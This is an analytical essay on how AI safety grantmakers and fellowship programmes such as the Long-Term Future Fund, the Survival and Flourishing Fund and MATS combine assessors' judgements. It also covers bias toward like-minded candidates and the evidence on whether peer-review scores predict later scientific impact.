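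Discussion helps less than most panel members probably think. Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels score the same 65 proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed with each other no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. Pier and colleagues found that discussion raised agreement within a panel but lowered it between panels, which suggests that each group settles on its own view. In the TASTE experiment, only the confident researchers agreed more with outsiders after discussion.

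Carpenter and colleagues found that discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. That may be because groups give disproportionate weight to one reviewer's negative information, an effect for which Wang also cites evidence. A panel that discusses applications may therefore drift towards consensus, and the errors that come with it, even if its official rule is to average scores.

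Meetings are still useful because a colleague can point out that someone has misread a proposal. But assessors should write down their scores before they meet, so that the organisation can see whether a score changed because of a new fact or only because someone spoke persuasively.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund voted

Officially, the Long-Term Future Fund decided on grants by averaging scores. It assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average passed a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of its history and 2.9 in 2023. Because scores could be negative, one manager who strongly opposed a grant had something close to a veto. For example, scores of 5, 5 and −2 average 2.67, which would have passed the earlier threshold but not the 2023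 one.

In practice, the fund often relied on one trusted person to evaluate an application. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, estimated that two or three managers rated each application, and more when the decision was close or the grant was large. Another manager said in the same discussion that one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then quickly checked them. Both accounts may be right if the second or third rating took only a few minutes. The managers were overwhelmed with applications at the time and had mostly stopped discussing them.

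An applicant's chances depend a good deal on which manager gets the application. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public, Adam Gleave said he thought it was hard to do great work independently, and that he wanted a compelling reason why no organisation would suit the applicant. He said some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people working alone. An independent researcher would have had better odds with one of those colleagues. Averaging the managers' opinions would have reduced the difference, but they also said they had kept the team small because more people would be harder to coordinate.

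Zhang describes disagreements that averaging handles badly. Sometimes one manager believed a project could be hugely important and the others didn't. In other cases no manager found the project convincing, but the applicant had useful past work or good endorsements, and managers differed over how much that should count. In the first case averaging lets the other managers outweigh the enthusiast, and in the second it can lead to approval of a project that nobody believes in.

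The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a very similar procedure, in which other managers read the principal investigator's written assessment before they score. This saves time and can show them facts they would have missed. It also leads them to share some of the principal investigator's errors, which averaging the scores can't remove. A second manager could instead score the application before reading the assessment and revise the score afterwards, and the fund would keep both scores.

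### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process is closer to the enthusiast rule. An application normally first needs approval from a speculator, one of several trusted people who can award small advance grants. Over 95% of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. Each of the fund's Recommenders then estimates how much good an organisation would do with its first dollar and how quickly the value of further money would fall.

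In an earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, software used these estimates to allocate money for each Recommender in turn. On each turn, it gave $1,000 to the organisation that Recommender valued most at that point. An organisation could do well if one Recommender put it first, even if the other five thought it worthless. The funders also decided how much money each Recommender controlled.

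The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve Recommenders in three tracks. The fund added an artificial one, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averaged all twelve with equal weight. It used this average to direct $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, about a tenth, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The table shows three of the recipients, including SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and FAR AI, a safety research group.

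| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

These gaps exaggerate how much the Recommenders disagreed. Once one Recommender has given an organisation most of what it can use, the others have good reason to spend their money elsewhere, even if they admire the organisation. FAR AI's row suggests that many Recommenders thought fairly well of it and few put it first.

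One weakness of the process, compared with averaging, is that a Recommender who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it but can't lower its score. In the earlier round, any Recommender could at first keep a disputed grant off the public list. The group unanimously gave up that right, because a Recommender who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse the grant. One of them later proposed allowing negative scores and, before the turn-taking began, funding the organisations that most Recommenders wanted to support. The second change would stop Recommenders from holding back in the hope that somebody else would fund those organisations.

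The Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly asked for suggestions of people to serve as Recommenders in 2026. Changing Recommenders between rounds prevents one group's shared errors from determining whether the same applicant is funded year after year, though it doesn't make any single round more accurate.

### How MATS chooses mentors, and how mentors choose fellows

MATS also uses several assessors to choose its mentors, who in turn choose fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. They asked for about 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80. MATS recruited 12 advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy groups and funders. Four advisers reviewed the typical applicant, and all but one applicant had at least three reviews. MATS accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, then added some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the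 range of research. For neglected subjects, it gave special attention to the opinions of advisers who specialised in them.

This mixture of rules is sensible. The average settles the clear cases, where individual error matters most, and the exceptions below 7 partly correct for the advisers' shared preferences, which MATS said it was worried about. But MATS's staff chose the exceptions, so they made some of the judgements instead of the advisers.

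At first, MATS kept the advisers anonymous and published only totals, such as how many worked in each field. One reader objected that these totals gave outsiders too little information to decide whether to trust the process, and asked MATS to name the advisers, or at least let them choose to be named. MATS replied that anonymity let advisers rate honestly without fear of pressure or reprisals. The reader answered that anonymous review is fairly recent in science and doesn't have a great record. MATS later named some of the advisers for that cohort and the next, but didn't publish their ratings. This seems the right compromise, because outsiders need the names to judge whether the advisers are likely to share a blind spot, but don't need to know how each adviser rated a colleague.

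Mentors then choose fellows from the applicants who pass the central review. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite score with the order in which 25 mentor groups ranked their applicants for summer 2026. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, range from −0.60 to 0.88. Seven are negative, and the median is 0.20.

MATS concludes that groups vary substantially in how closely they follow the score, but chance could explain nearly all of the variation. Most groups ranked between 5 and 13 people. If every group's ranking were unrelated to the score, correlations from groups of these sizes would have a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the actual standard deviation is about 0.42. MATS does warn that the figures for individual groups are only suggestive.

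The average correlation, about 0.15, is more informative. Among applicants whom a group liked enough to rank, the central score only weakly predicted which ones it liked best. Range restriction accounts for part of this, since these applicants had already passed the central review and the group's own selection. The score is more useful for deciding which applications a mentor should read than for challenging the mentor's final ranking.

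### The dispute over written rubrics

An organisation can also make its assessors more consistent by telling them what to score. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, shut down in 2025 after five large AI safety funders turned it down. Its head then published a critique arguing that these funders judged most governance grants informally, with no written scoring. The rejections contained no scores, and some gave no reasons. The critic had an obvious stake, and the complaint was about governance and advocacy, not alignment research.

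The critic had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness grants in the United States. Judges awarded points under a published rubric, and the organisers published the results. An applicant could earn up to eight points, for example, for providing as many apartments as promised. The critic wanted AI safety funders to choose their criteria and weights in advance and score every application against them. Funders could still overrule the total if they explained why. The critic argued that without such scores, a funder can't tell whether it is backing what it values or what its staff happen to like.

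In reply, a Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any working fund had formal criteria, but the critic gave counterexamples from other charities. The manager's better point was that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, so it had no common criteria to write down. Another grantmaker feared that applicants would do things just to score points, such as holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A third had once suggested estimating how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did publish its main considerations, including track record and strategic judgement, but said it weighed them as a whole.

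Not all grantmakers defended the informal approach. Two years earlier, Zhang had written that funders should estimate in detail what their grants were worth and carefully review how past grants had turned out, but that they weren't competent enough to do either.

A rubric can reduce individual error. Wang cites evidence that panels weigh criteria unevenly when they combine separate scores into an overall judgement, and the TASTE researchers often disagreed because one valued novelty more than the other did. Explicit weights would remove that source of noise. Structured interviews also seem to work better than unstructured ones for ordinary jobs.

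But the example of homelessness grants doesn't transfer easily to research taste. Anyone can count apartments, but a funder that counted papers would favour the researcher who polished a lie-detecting probe for a year over the one who first checked whether the work was worth doing. The funder can instead include a question in its rubric about whether the applicant named a result that would change their mind, though graders will sometimes disagree about the answer.

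A common rubric can also lead assessors to make the same mistakes. If five managers all follow a rubric that undervalues novelty, they will reject the same unusual applicants, and no disagreement among them will reveal the error. Their mistakes would partly cancel out if they each weighed novelty differently. A fund could limit this problem by agreeing on what each score means but having each manager set and explain their own weights in advance.

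A fund could test the rubric cheaply by having two managers rescore 50 old applications with and without it. If the rubric didn't improve their agreement, it probably wouldn't be worth the trouble. If it did, the fund would still need to check how the grants had turned out.

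## When assessors favour people who think as they do

Suppose two candidates reason equally well about whether interpretability will help with much more capable AI systems, but one concludes that it will and the other that it won't. An assessor who has spent five years on interpretability gives the first an 8 and the second a 6, and believes the first showed better judgement.

Viewpoint resemblance is the similarity between a candidate's opinions on alignment and the assessor's own. The worry about it fits in one line:

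rating = quality + b × resemblance + error

If b is positive, assessors give higher ratings to people who think more like them, even when the quality of the work is the same. An assessor who mostly hires people who agree with them doesn't necessarily have a positive b, because good candidates may agree with them more often. To find out, researchers have to show different assessors the same work or measure its quality in some other way.

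### Agreement as evidence of good judgement

Assessors can reasonably defend favouring candidates who think as they do. If the assessors are good judges themselves, a candidate who reaches the same conclusions is more likely to be a good judge too, so the higher rating is correct.

The size of this effect depends on how often the assessor is right. Take a yes-or-no question that strong candidates get right 70% of the time and weak ones 50%, and let p be the chance that the assessor is right. A candidate and an assessor agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

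chance that a strong candidate agrees = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

chance that a weak candidate agrees = 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

Dividing the first by the second shows how far agreement should move the assessor towards "strong".

| Chance that the assessor is right | Strong candidates who agree | Weak candidates who agree | Odds in favour of "strong" multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66% | 50% | 1.32 |
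| 0.7 | 58% | 50% | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 54% | 50% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 46% | 50% | 0.92 |

So the defence works for an assessor who is usually right, but agreement is weak evidence even then. Agreement with an assessor who is right 90% of the time would raise a candidate's chance of being strong from 20% to only 25%. It would take agreement on five questions to match praise from one discerning referee, which multiplied the odds by 4 in the earlier example. The questions would also have to be unrelated. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly will probably also think there is time for slow research programmes, so agreeing with the assessor on both is little more evidence than agreeing on one.

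An assessor who is right half the time learns nothing from a candidate's agreement, and for one who is right 40% of the time, agreement is slight evidence against the candidate. This matters in alignment because experienced researchers disagree about so many of its main questions. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, an assessor picked at random from among them has a 50% chance of being right, whichever answer is correct. If they split 60:40, that chance is at most 60%, so agreement multiplies the odds by at most 1.08.

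An assessor may be better than average on the question, but people on the other side think the same of themselves. To claim a 0.9 chance of being right, the assessor needs evidence from outside the dispute, such as a record of correct predictions. And if experienced researchers split evenly, it's hard to see why strong beginners would be right 70% of the time. If strong beginners do no better than weak ones on that question, agreement with the assessor is no evidence that a candidate is strong, however good the assessor is.

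Assessors should therefore treat the two kinds of question differently. Nearly everyone competent agrees that a probe's high accuracy on prompted lies doesn't show that it catches unprompted ones, so a candidate who gets this wrong deserves a lower mark. But an unpopular answer on whether interpretability will scale isn't by itself a reason to mark a candidate down.

The calculation also assumes that the candidate and the assessor make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both learned the subject from the same few essays. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists come to share data, methods and collaborators, they feel surer of their results while the chance of genuine replication falls. Alignment is a small field where people read the same forums, so it is probably more prone to this problem than most fields.

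### The MATS question about AI risks

MATS has data on one measure that comes close to showing whether applicants think like their assessors. Applicants for summer 2026 ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS wanted to find out whether applicants were working on AI safety for the right reasons. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides 2,199 applicants into fifths by score.

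| Match with the reference ordering | Average score | Ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The score predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.646 in the whole pool and 0.612 among empirical-track applicants who reached the streams. MATS thinks the score adds little by that stage, but the two confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.607 to 0.688 and 0.562 to 0.661). The 90-minute research-taste test had an AUC of 0.634 among those who took it. MATS recommends keeping the question as a "cheap and effective screen", which seems right if the only criterion is whether it predicts mentors' choices.

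What the question screens for is less clear. On a charitable reading, it measures understanding and motivation, because someone who has thought seriously about what could go wrong with AI will put the risks in a sensible order, while someone who mainly wants a machine-learning job may not. Exposure to the field doesn't explain the result, because MATS also counted the kinds of safety course, programme and organisation applicants had been involved with, and that count barely predicted ranking (AUC 0.525).

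On the other reading, the question measures whether applicants agree with orthodox views. An applicant might have good reasons to rank the concentration of power in a few hands above loss of control over AI systems. If the reference ordering reverses the two, the applicant loses marks for an opinion that some experienced researchers share. The analysis doesn't give the reference ordering. If it only committed to human extinction being worse than annoying chatbots, this reading would be hard to take seriously, but a full ordering probably has to take sides on some disputed comparisons.

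These data fit both readings, since the outcome is whom the mentors wanted. The figures would rise from the top of the table to the bottom if mentors value understanding, but also if they share the reference ordering and like people who agree with them. The score also leaves out the applicant's reasons.

MATS could learn more by splitting the score into one for comparisons on which nearly all alignment researchers agree and one for the rest. If only the first score predicted mentors' choices, the charitable reading would be more plausible. If the second also predicted them, mentors would probably be favouring people who think like them, because agreement on an evenly disputed question is almost no evidence of quality.

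A memo within MATS argues for filtering applicants more aggressively on their commitment to AI safety. Of the 188 people mentors ranked in this sample, about 40 were in the lowest two-fifths on that measure. A strict cut-off there would have excluded about a fifth of the people the mentors wanted.

Researchers also disagree about whether to select for this kind of commitment. Some would be very reluctant to recruit anyone who doesn't care deeply about catastrophic risk. Others would rather recruit people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, and see concern about risk as at best a rough proxy for that.

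### The same methods with opposite results

The cleanest way to hold quality fixed is to give referees the same work with different conclusions. Mahoney did this in *Publication Prejudices* (1977) with 75 psychologists who had refereed for a journal that promoted behaviourism. He sent them a paper reporting an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists mostly denied that it does.

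Every referee got the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view. For another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the curves so that the same numbers contradicted it. A third group saw no results. He received 67 reviews, and the table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Results fit the referees' presumed view | Results contradict it | No results shown |
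|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The methods were identical, yet referees rated them 1.8 points higher when they liked the results. (Two more groups saw ambiguous results with a discussion favouring one side or the other, and mostly recommended rejection either way.)

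Because of a typing error, the manuscript described eight children divided into groups of three, while its table of results listed twelve children. Only 25% of the referees who saw welcome results pointed out the error, compared with 71% of those who saw unwelcome ones.

The referees could defend part of this. A person with good evidence that rewards are harmless should suspect a paper that finds otherwise, and should look harder for errors in it. But that doesn't excuse the referees for missing a real error in a paper whose results they liked. An assessor with the same habit would find the flaws in a rival's research plan and approve an ally's without looking as hard, though every criticism of the rival's plan might be correct.

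Mahoney's main comparison involves only 26 referees, and he inferred their opinions from the journal they worked for. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a larger experiment, in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals read a report of a trial that found either a difference between treatments or no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its methods lower marks. This experiment concerns a preference for positive results, rather than for one's own opinions. Such a preference can't explain Mahoney's finding, because both versions in his experiment reported a clear effect, in opposite directions.

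The effects may well be smaller than these experiments suggest. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports a later study in which reviewers preferred significant results, but not by a huge amount.

### Friendship, topic and school of thought

Assessors tend to agree with their friends, so it is difficult to tell whether they are favouring a friend or someone who thinks as they do. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, tried to separate the two kinds of favouritism using 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. The journal asks reviewers only whether the science is valid, not whether it is new or important, and accepts about 70% of submissions, so reviewers have little reason to do anyone favours.

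On a scale from 1 to 4, reviewers still scored authors about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were in the network of co-authors. A former co-author would therefore give roughly 0.22 points more than someone three or more steps away. Friendship could explain why former co-authors were more generous. It does not explain well why reviewers who only shared a co-author with the author were also more generous than people further away, since neither group had much to gain.

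Teplitskiy and colleagues think the better explanation is schools of thought, meaning groups of researchers who share views on disputed scientific questions and tend to work together. If so, asking close colleagues to step aside would remove only part of the bias, because the remaining reviewers could still belong to the author's school.

The study didn't directly measure anyone's opinions or the manuscripts' true quality. Close reviewers may have been too kind, or distant ones too harsh. Close reviewers may also have understood the methods better. The journal didn't choose reviewers at random, and authors had nominated more than half of the reviewers who were their former co-authors.

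Travis and Collins (1991) found more direct signs of the same thing when they observed British committees awarding physics grants. They distinguished favouritism towards people from particular institutions from favouritism towards particular ideas, and thought the second mattered more. Teplitskiy and colleagues quote one committee member who said of a set of referees, "It's a club", and another who asked for further reports on a proposal because all its referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society". These observations can't show how often a shared opinion changed a decision, but they do show that members who know which referees think alike can sometimes correct for it.

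Assessors who share a bias don't always notice it, but one evaluator in a study of humanities and social science funding admitted to the sociologist Michèle Lamont that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you".

Sharing a topic with an applicant is different from sharing their views, and it can have the opposite effect on an assessor's judgement. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which gave 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them. Boudreau and colleagues compared the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own papers.

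Later papers disagree about what the original study found. Wang writes that evaluators mark down work further from their own, while *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) says that they judge closer work more harshly. The original paper supports the second account. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and the closest evaluators scored about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones.

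Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's faults. They looked for signs that evaluators were protecting their own interests, such as unusual harshness towards the proposals closest to their own expertise, and found none. Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, although a little novelty helped. The experiment couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

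The keywords capture topics, not opinions. An interpretability researcher and a critic who has spent years showing that interpretability methods fail would have very similar keywords. So this result doesn't conflict with the one about schools of thought. But it means a candidate may get a lower score simply because an expert read the application, which is unfair if a generalist read the next one.

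Li's study of the US National Institutes of Health, which found reviewers both better informed and more biased in their own area, seems harder to reconcile with it. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an early draft of the study, explains the method. The data cover almost 100,000 applications, and a reviewer counts as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Review committees have permanent members, who carry more influence, and temporary ones. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

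A biased reviewer should raise the chances of every related application, while a well-informed one should raise the chances of the good ones and lower those of the bad. Li applied this test to rejected applications too, by finding papers that the applicants had published on the same work anyway and counting their citations. Li found evidence of both bias and expertise. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that in the final version of Li's paper, each extra permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 2.2%. If that is a relative increase, as in the draft, it would take a 20% chance to about 20.4%.

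The draft estimates that treating related applicants as unrelated would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3%. Citations may somewhat overstate the reviewers' skill, because a reviewer from a large school of thought can predict what that school will later cite.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result is the opposite of Li's. The NIH reviewers in Li's study knew who the applicants were and discussed them in a meeting. Li also measured closeness by citations, while Boudreau and colleagues used shared keywords. People usually cite work they have found useful, so a citation is better evidence of a similar viewpoint than a keyword match is. If these differences explain the results, experts are hard on anonymous work in their own area and kinder to people whose work they already think well of.

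Evidence on hiring is less directly related to research taste, but it shows how openly assessors can favour people like themselves. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed recruitment at one firm. More than half of the interviewees ranked cultural fit first when judging interviews, by which they largely meant similar leisure interests, backgrounds and ways of presenting oneself. Rivera didn't test whether the people they chose did their jobs better.

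An alignment team has more reason to want candidates who share its research views than its hobbies, because a researcher who thinks the team's agenda is hopeless may not work on it with much energy. That is a fair reason not to hire someone, but it isn't evidence of poor taste, so the team should record it separately from its judgement of taste, especially if it will later give another employer its opinion of the candidate. A funder who will never work with the applicant has much less need for such agreement.

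### How candidates learn to agree

Assessors in alignment publish their opinions, so candidates can easily learn them. For example, any candidate who had read Adam Gleave's doubts about independent work would have had a strong reason to explain why no organisation would suit them.

A lot of the imitation is innocent. A newcomer prepares for an interview by reading a mentor's essays, finds them convincing and hasn't yet read anyone who disagrees. Six months later the newcomer sincerely holds the mentor's views and uses the mentor's vocabulary. Other candidates write what they think will work. They can use a language model to infer an assessor's opinions from years of forum posts, and what they write will look much like the work of someone who sincerely holds those opinions.

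Agreement quickly loses its value as evidence when candidates imitate the assessor. In the earlier example, 66% of strong candidates and 50% of weak ones agreed with an assessor who was right 90% of the time. Suppose 32% of the weak candidates now copy the assessor's answer and none of the strong ones do. Then 66% of the weak candidates also agree (all of the copiers and half of the others), so agreement doesn't distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. If more than 32% of the weak candidates copy, agreement counts slightly against a candidate.

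Imitation can also change the whole field's opinion. Suppose 60% of assessors hold one view on a disputed question, and each assessor is twice as likely to accept a candidate who shares their own view. If newcomers are evenly split, 53% of those accepted will hold the majority view, so the field becomes more balanced. But if newcomers copy the field and are split 60:40, 63% of those accepted will hold it. If each accepted cohort then became the next set of assessors, and newcomers kept matching the field's split, the majority would grow to 67%, 72%, 78% and 83% over the next four rounds, although nobody had learned anything new about the question.

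Real fields turn over more slowly than this, and evidence sometimes changes people's minds. Still, each new cohort would agree more with the assessors in the majority, who could easily take this as a sign that they had been right. Closed circles of referees would speed this up, since newcomers with other views would have nobody to vouch for them.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to grade a candidate's reasons separately from the conclusion. Oliver Habryka did this informally when he praised how Alexander Turner worked but doubted that the research would get far. The grading sheet for the sycophancy plan also separated the two, since it had no row for the recommendation.

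Separate rows may not be enough, however. Among Mahoney's referees who saw clear results, ratings of the methods correlated at 0.94 with the final recommendation, which looks like the halo effect again. Hiding the candidate's conclusion would be safer. The candidate could first write what evidence would support each answer, then say on a separate page which answer they believe. The grader would mark the first page before reading the second.

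Hiding the conclusions has two drawbacks. Mahoney's referees agreed with one another even less about methods (0.03) than about whether to publish (0.30), although most had expected to agree at around 0.7. Hiding the conclusions could therefore replace some bias with more noise, and the assessor would need more graders. It also keeps graders from checking whether the conclusions are right, and someone who argues well for a project that can't work will still spend a year on it. Where a question has a settled answer, the grader should mark the answer too.

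An assessor can also ask for the best case against the candidate's view. A candidate who has copied the assessor's views will often know only one side. Somebody who holds the opposing view should grade the answer, because people are poor judges of whether a summary is fair to a view they reject. But the exercise favours people who have practised debating, and a language model can write a fair case for almost any position. A person can also describe both sides accurately without knowing which is right. It helps to then ask which opposing argument worries the candidate most, and what result would change their mind.

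Assessors could do the same exercise themselves by writing the best case for each shortlisted candidate they want to reject. For a shortlist of 30, this would take an afternoon or two.

Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the professional network, which in alignment would mean using assessors from rival schools of thought. Suppose each assessor adds a point for candidates from their own school and takes a point off everyone else. A panel from one school would score its own candidates two points above equally good rivals. With one assessor from each of two schools, equally good candidates from those schools would get the same score.

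But a candidate who belongs to neither school loses a point with both assessors and ends up a point behind candidates from either school. So a panel of assessors from rival schools can be rather unfair to anyone with a new idea, even though it is fair to the established schools. Such panels also work badly when decisions must be unanimous, because each school could then block the other's candidates.

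The best rival assessor is someone who knows the topic and disagrees about it. Li's results support keeping assessors who understand the area, while the neuroscience reviews suggest not taking them all from one school. To judge a proposal on interpretability, a funder could pair an enthusiast with a sceptic who has run interpretability experiments. A sceptic who has never tried the methods would lack the expertise. The drawback is that few people fit the description, and most of them are busy.

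Hiding candidates' names would remove the advantage of prestige and make it harder to favour friends, but assessors could still favour people who share their opinions, because those opinions are visible in the text. In an experiment described by Henry in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*, reviewers for an orthopaedics journal were more likely to recommend a paper when they could see that its authors were distinguished. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, evaluators marked down very novel proposals even though they didn't know who had written them.

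Hiding names also hides the candidate's track record and references, which are the main evidence of how someone chooses problems over several years. And in a small field, an assessor may recognise an author from the topic. A sensible compromise is to mark work tests and written answers without names, as MATS does with fellows' plans for an extension, and then read the rest of the file.

All of these remedies take assessors' time, so it would be useful to know how large the bias is in alignment. A fellowship could repeat Mahoney's experiment on its own mentors. It would write one answer to a disputed research question with two endings, give each mentor one version at random, and ask them to mark only the reasoning. Mentors would also give their opinions on several questions, including the disputed one, so that the fellowship could compare the marks from those who agreed with the ending they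 saw with the marks from those who didn't.

MATS has around 100 mentors, and about 25 in each group would usually be enough to detect a bias as large as the one Mahoney found in referees' ratings of methods. MATS should probably warn the mentors first that some of the answers they mark will be invented. Mahoney told his referees only afterwards, and 13 of the 57 who answered his questionnaire reacted badly, mostly because he had deceived them.

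## Whether early ratings of scientists predict what they later achieve

An assessor can favour like-minded candidates and still be good at spotting people who will do important work. Testing this means comparing the original ratings with what everyone had achieved years later. Alignment is too young to have much such evidence, but other sciences have a lot. Some studies followed ratings of projects and others ratings of people. The two kinds of study could give different results, because a panel might recognise a good plan without being able to tell who will come up with the next one.

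### Ratings of projects

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has the most data. Its panels rank each application against the others they have reviewed and give it a percentile score, where 0 is the best. The NIH then funds applications roughly in order of score.

Michael Lauer and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, followed 6,873 cardiovascular grants that the NIH's heart institute funded between 1980 and 2011. They checked whether each grant led to a paper among the most-cited tenth of papers on the same topic, of the same type and from the same year. The review panels' percentile scores predicted which grants would do so with an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The grants did well as a group, with 22% of their 62,468 papers reaching the top tenth, though the funding may explain this as much as the panels' choices do. The average grant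 produced two such papers, so the study tested whether scores predicted a fairly ordinary success.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha reached a more favourable conclusion in 2015. They followed 137,215 grants from across the NIH and counted the papers that acknowledged each grant and the citations to those papers. Among grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, a score that was worse by one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) went with about 20% fewer citations. After Li and Agha adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, career stage and institution, it went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. So roughly a quarter of the difference in citations that the scores predicted was also visible in the applicant's CV, and the panels had apparently learned the rest from the proposals.

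Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations and separated the more-cited half from the less-cited half with an AUC of 0.54. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% received no citations.

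### Why the same grants supported opposite conclusions

The relationship is almost equally strong in the two analyses, so range restriction may not be the explanation, even though Fang and colleagues excluded the grants with poor scores.

In Li and Agha's data, grants received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54. Dividing 54 by 574 gives a correlation of about 0.09, so scores account for less than 1% of the variation in citations. In the narrower sample, each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations and scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6, which again gives about 54 citations per standard deviation and a correlation of 0.09. The narrower range should have weakened the correlation, but score differences matter more among the best applications,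 which offset this.

The disagreement is mostly about which use of the scores matters. A ranking that raises average citations by 15% is useful to a funder that awards thousands of grants, but one that picks the better of two good proposals 54% of the time is little help to someone choosing between them. Fang and colleagues are concerned with the second case, and suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery.

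A funder hoping for rare successes has more reason to listen to panels. Li and Agha found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, a stronger association than with citations in general. Nearly all of this difference was at the very top of the ranking. A grant with a score near 0 produced about 0.05 more of these papers than one with a score of 10, a gap equal to the average number per grant. The difference between grants with scores of 20 and 30 was 0.0004.

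Fang and colleagues also suggest changes over time could have created some of the correlation. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and recent grants have better scores because the NIH has become more selective. This could affect their own figures, but it can't explain the correlation Li and Agha found, because they compared grants from the same year.

Evidence from other panels is similarly mixed. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between review scores and later citations in a research programme that funded 227 of 2,063 applications. Wang cites a review of 105 studies that concluded that grant review predicts performance weakly at best, and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work.

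Finished papers ought to be easier to judge than plans, but reviewers struggle with those as well. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. According to Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, they found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations among the accepted papers, and only a small one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. (At ICLR, average scores did help to pick out the rejected papers that would be cited more.)

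### Ratings of people

Fellowship committees try to judge what a person will do over many projects. An expert interviews each applicant to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) programme for young group leaders, and ten committee members then score the applicant separately from 1 to 10. *A New Family of Cumulative Indexes for Measuring Scientific Performance* covers 288 applicants from 2001 and 2002, of whom the committee approved 39.

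Lutz Bornmann and colleagues (2008) studied this and another EMBO programme in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* They found that the approved applicants clearly outperformed the rejected ones. They knew of only four earlier studies of how committees choose young scientists, and only one had looked at what the applicants published afterwards.

Bornmann and Daniel's research on the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, which awards fellowships in biomedicine, covered nearly 400 applicants, and its results matched those from EMBO. But it compared the papers that people had written before they applied. A committee could easily pass this test by picking the people with the best publication lists, even if it could not predict who would do well later.

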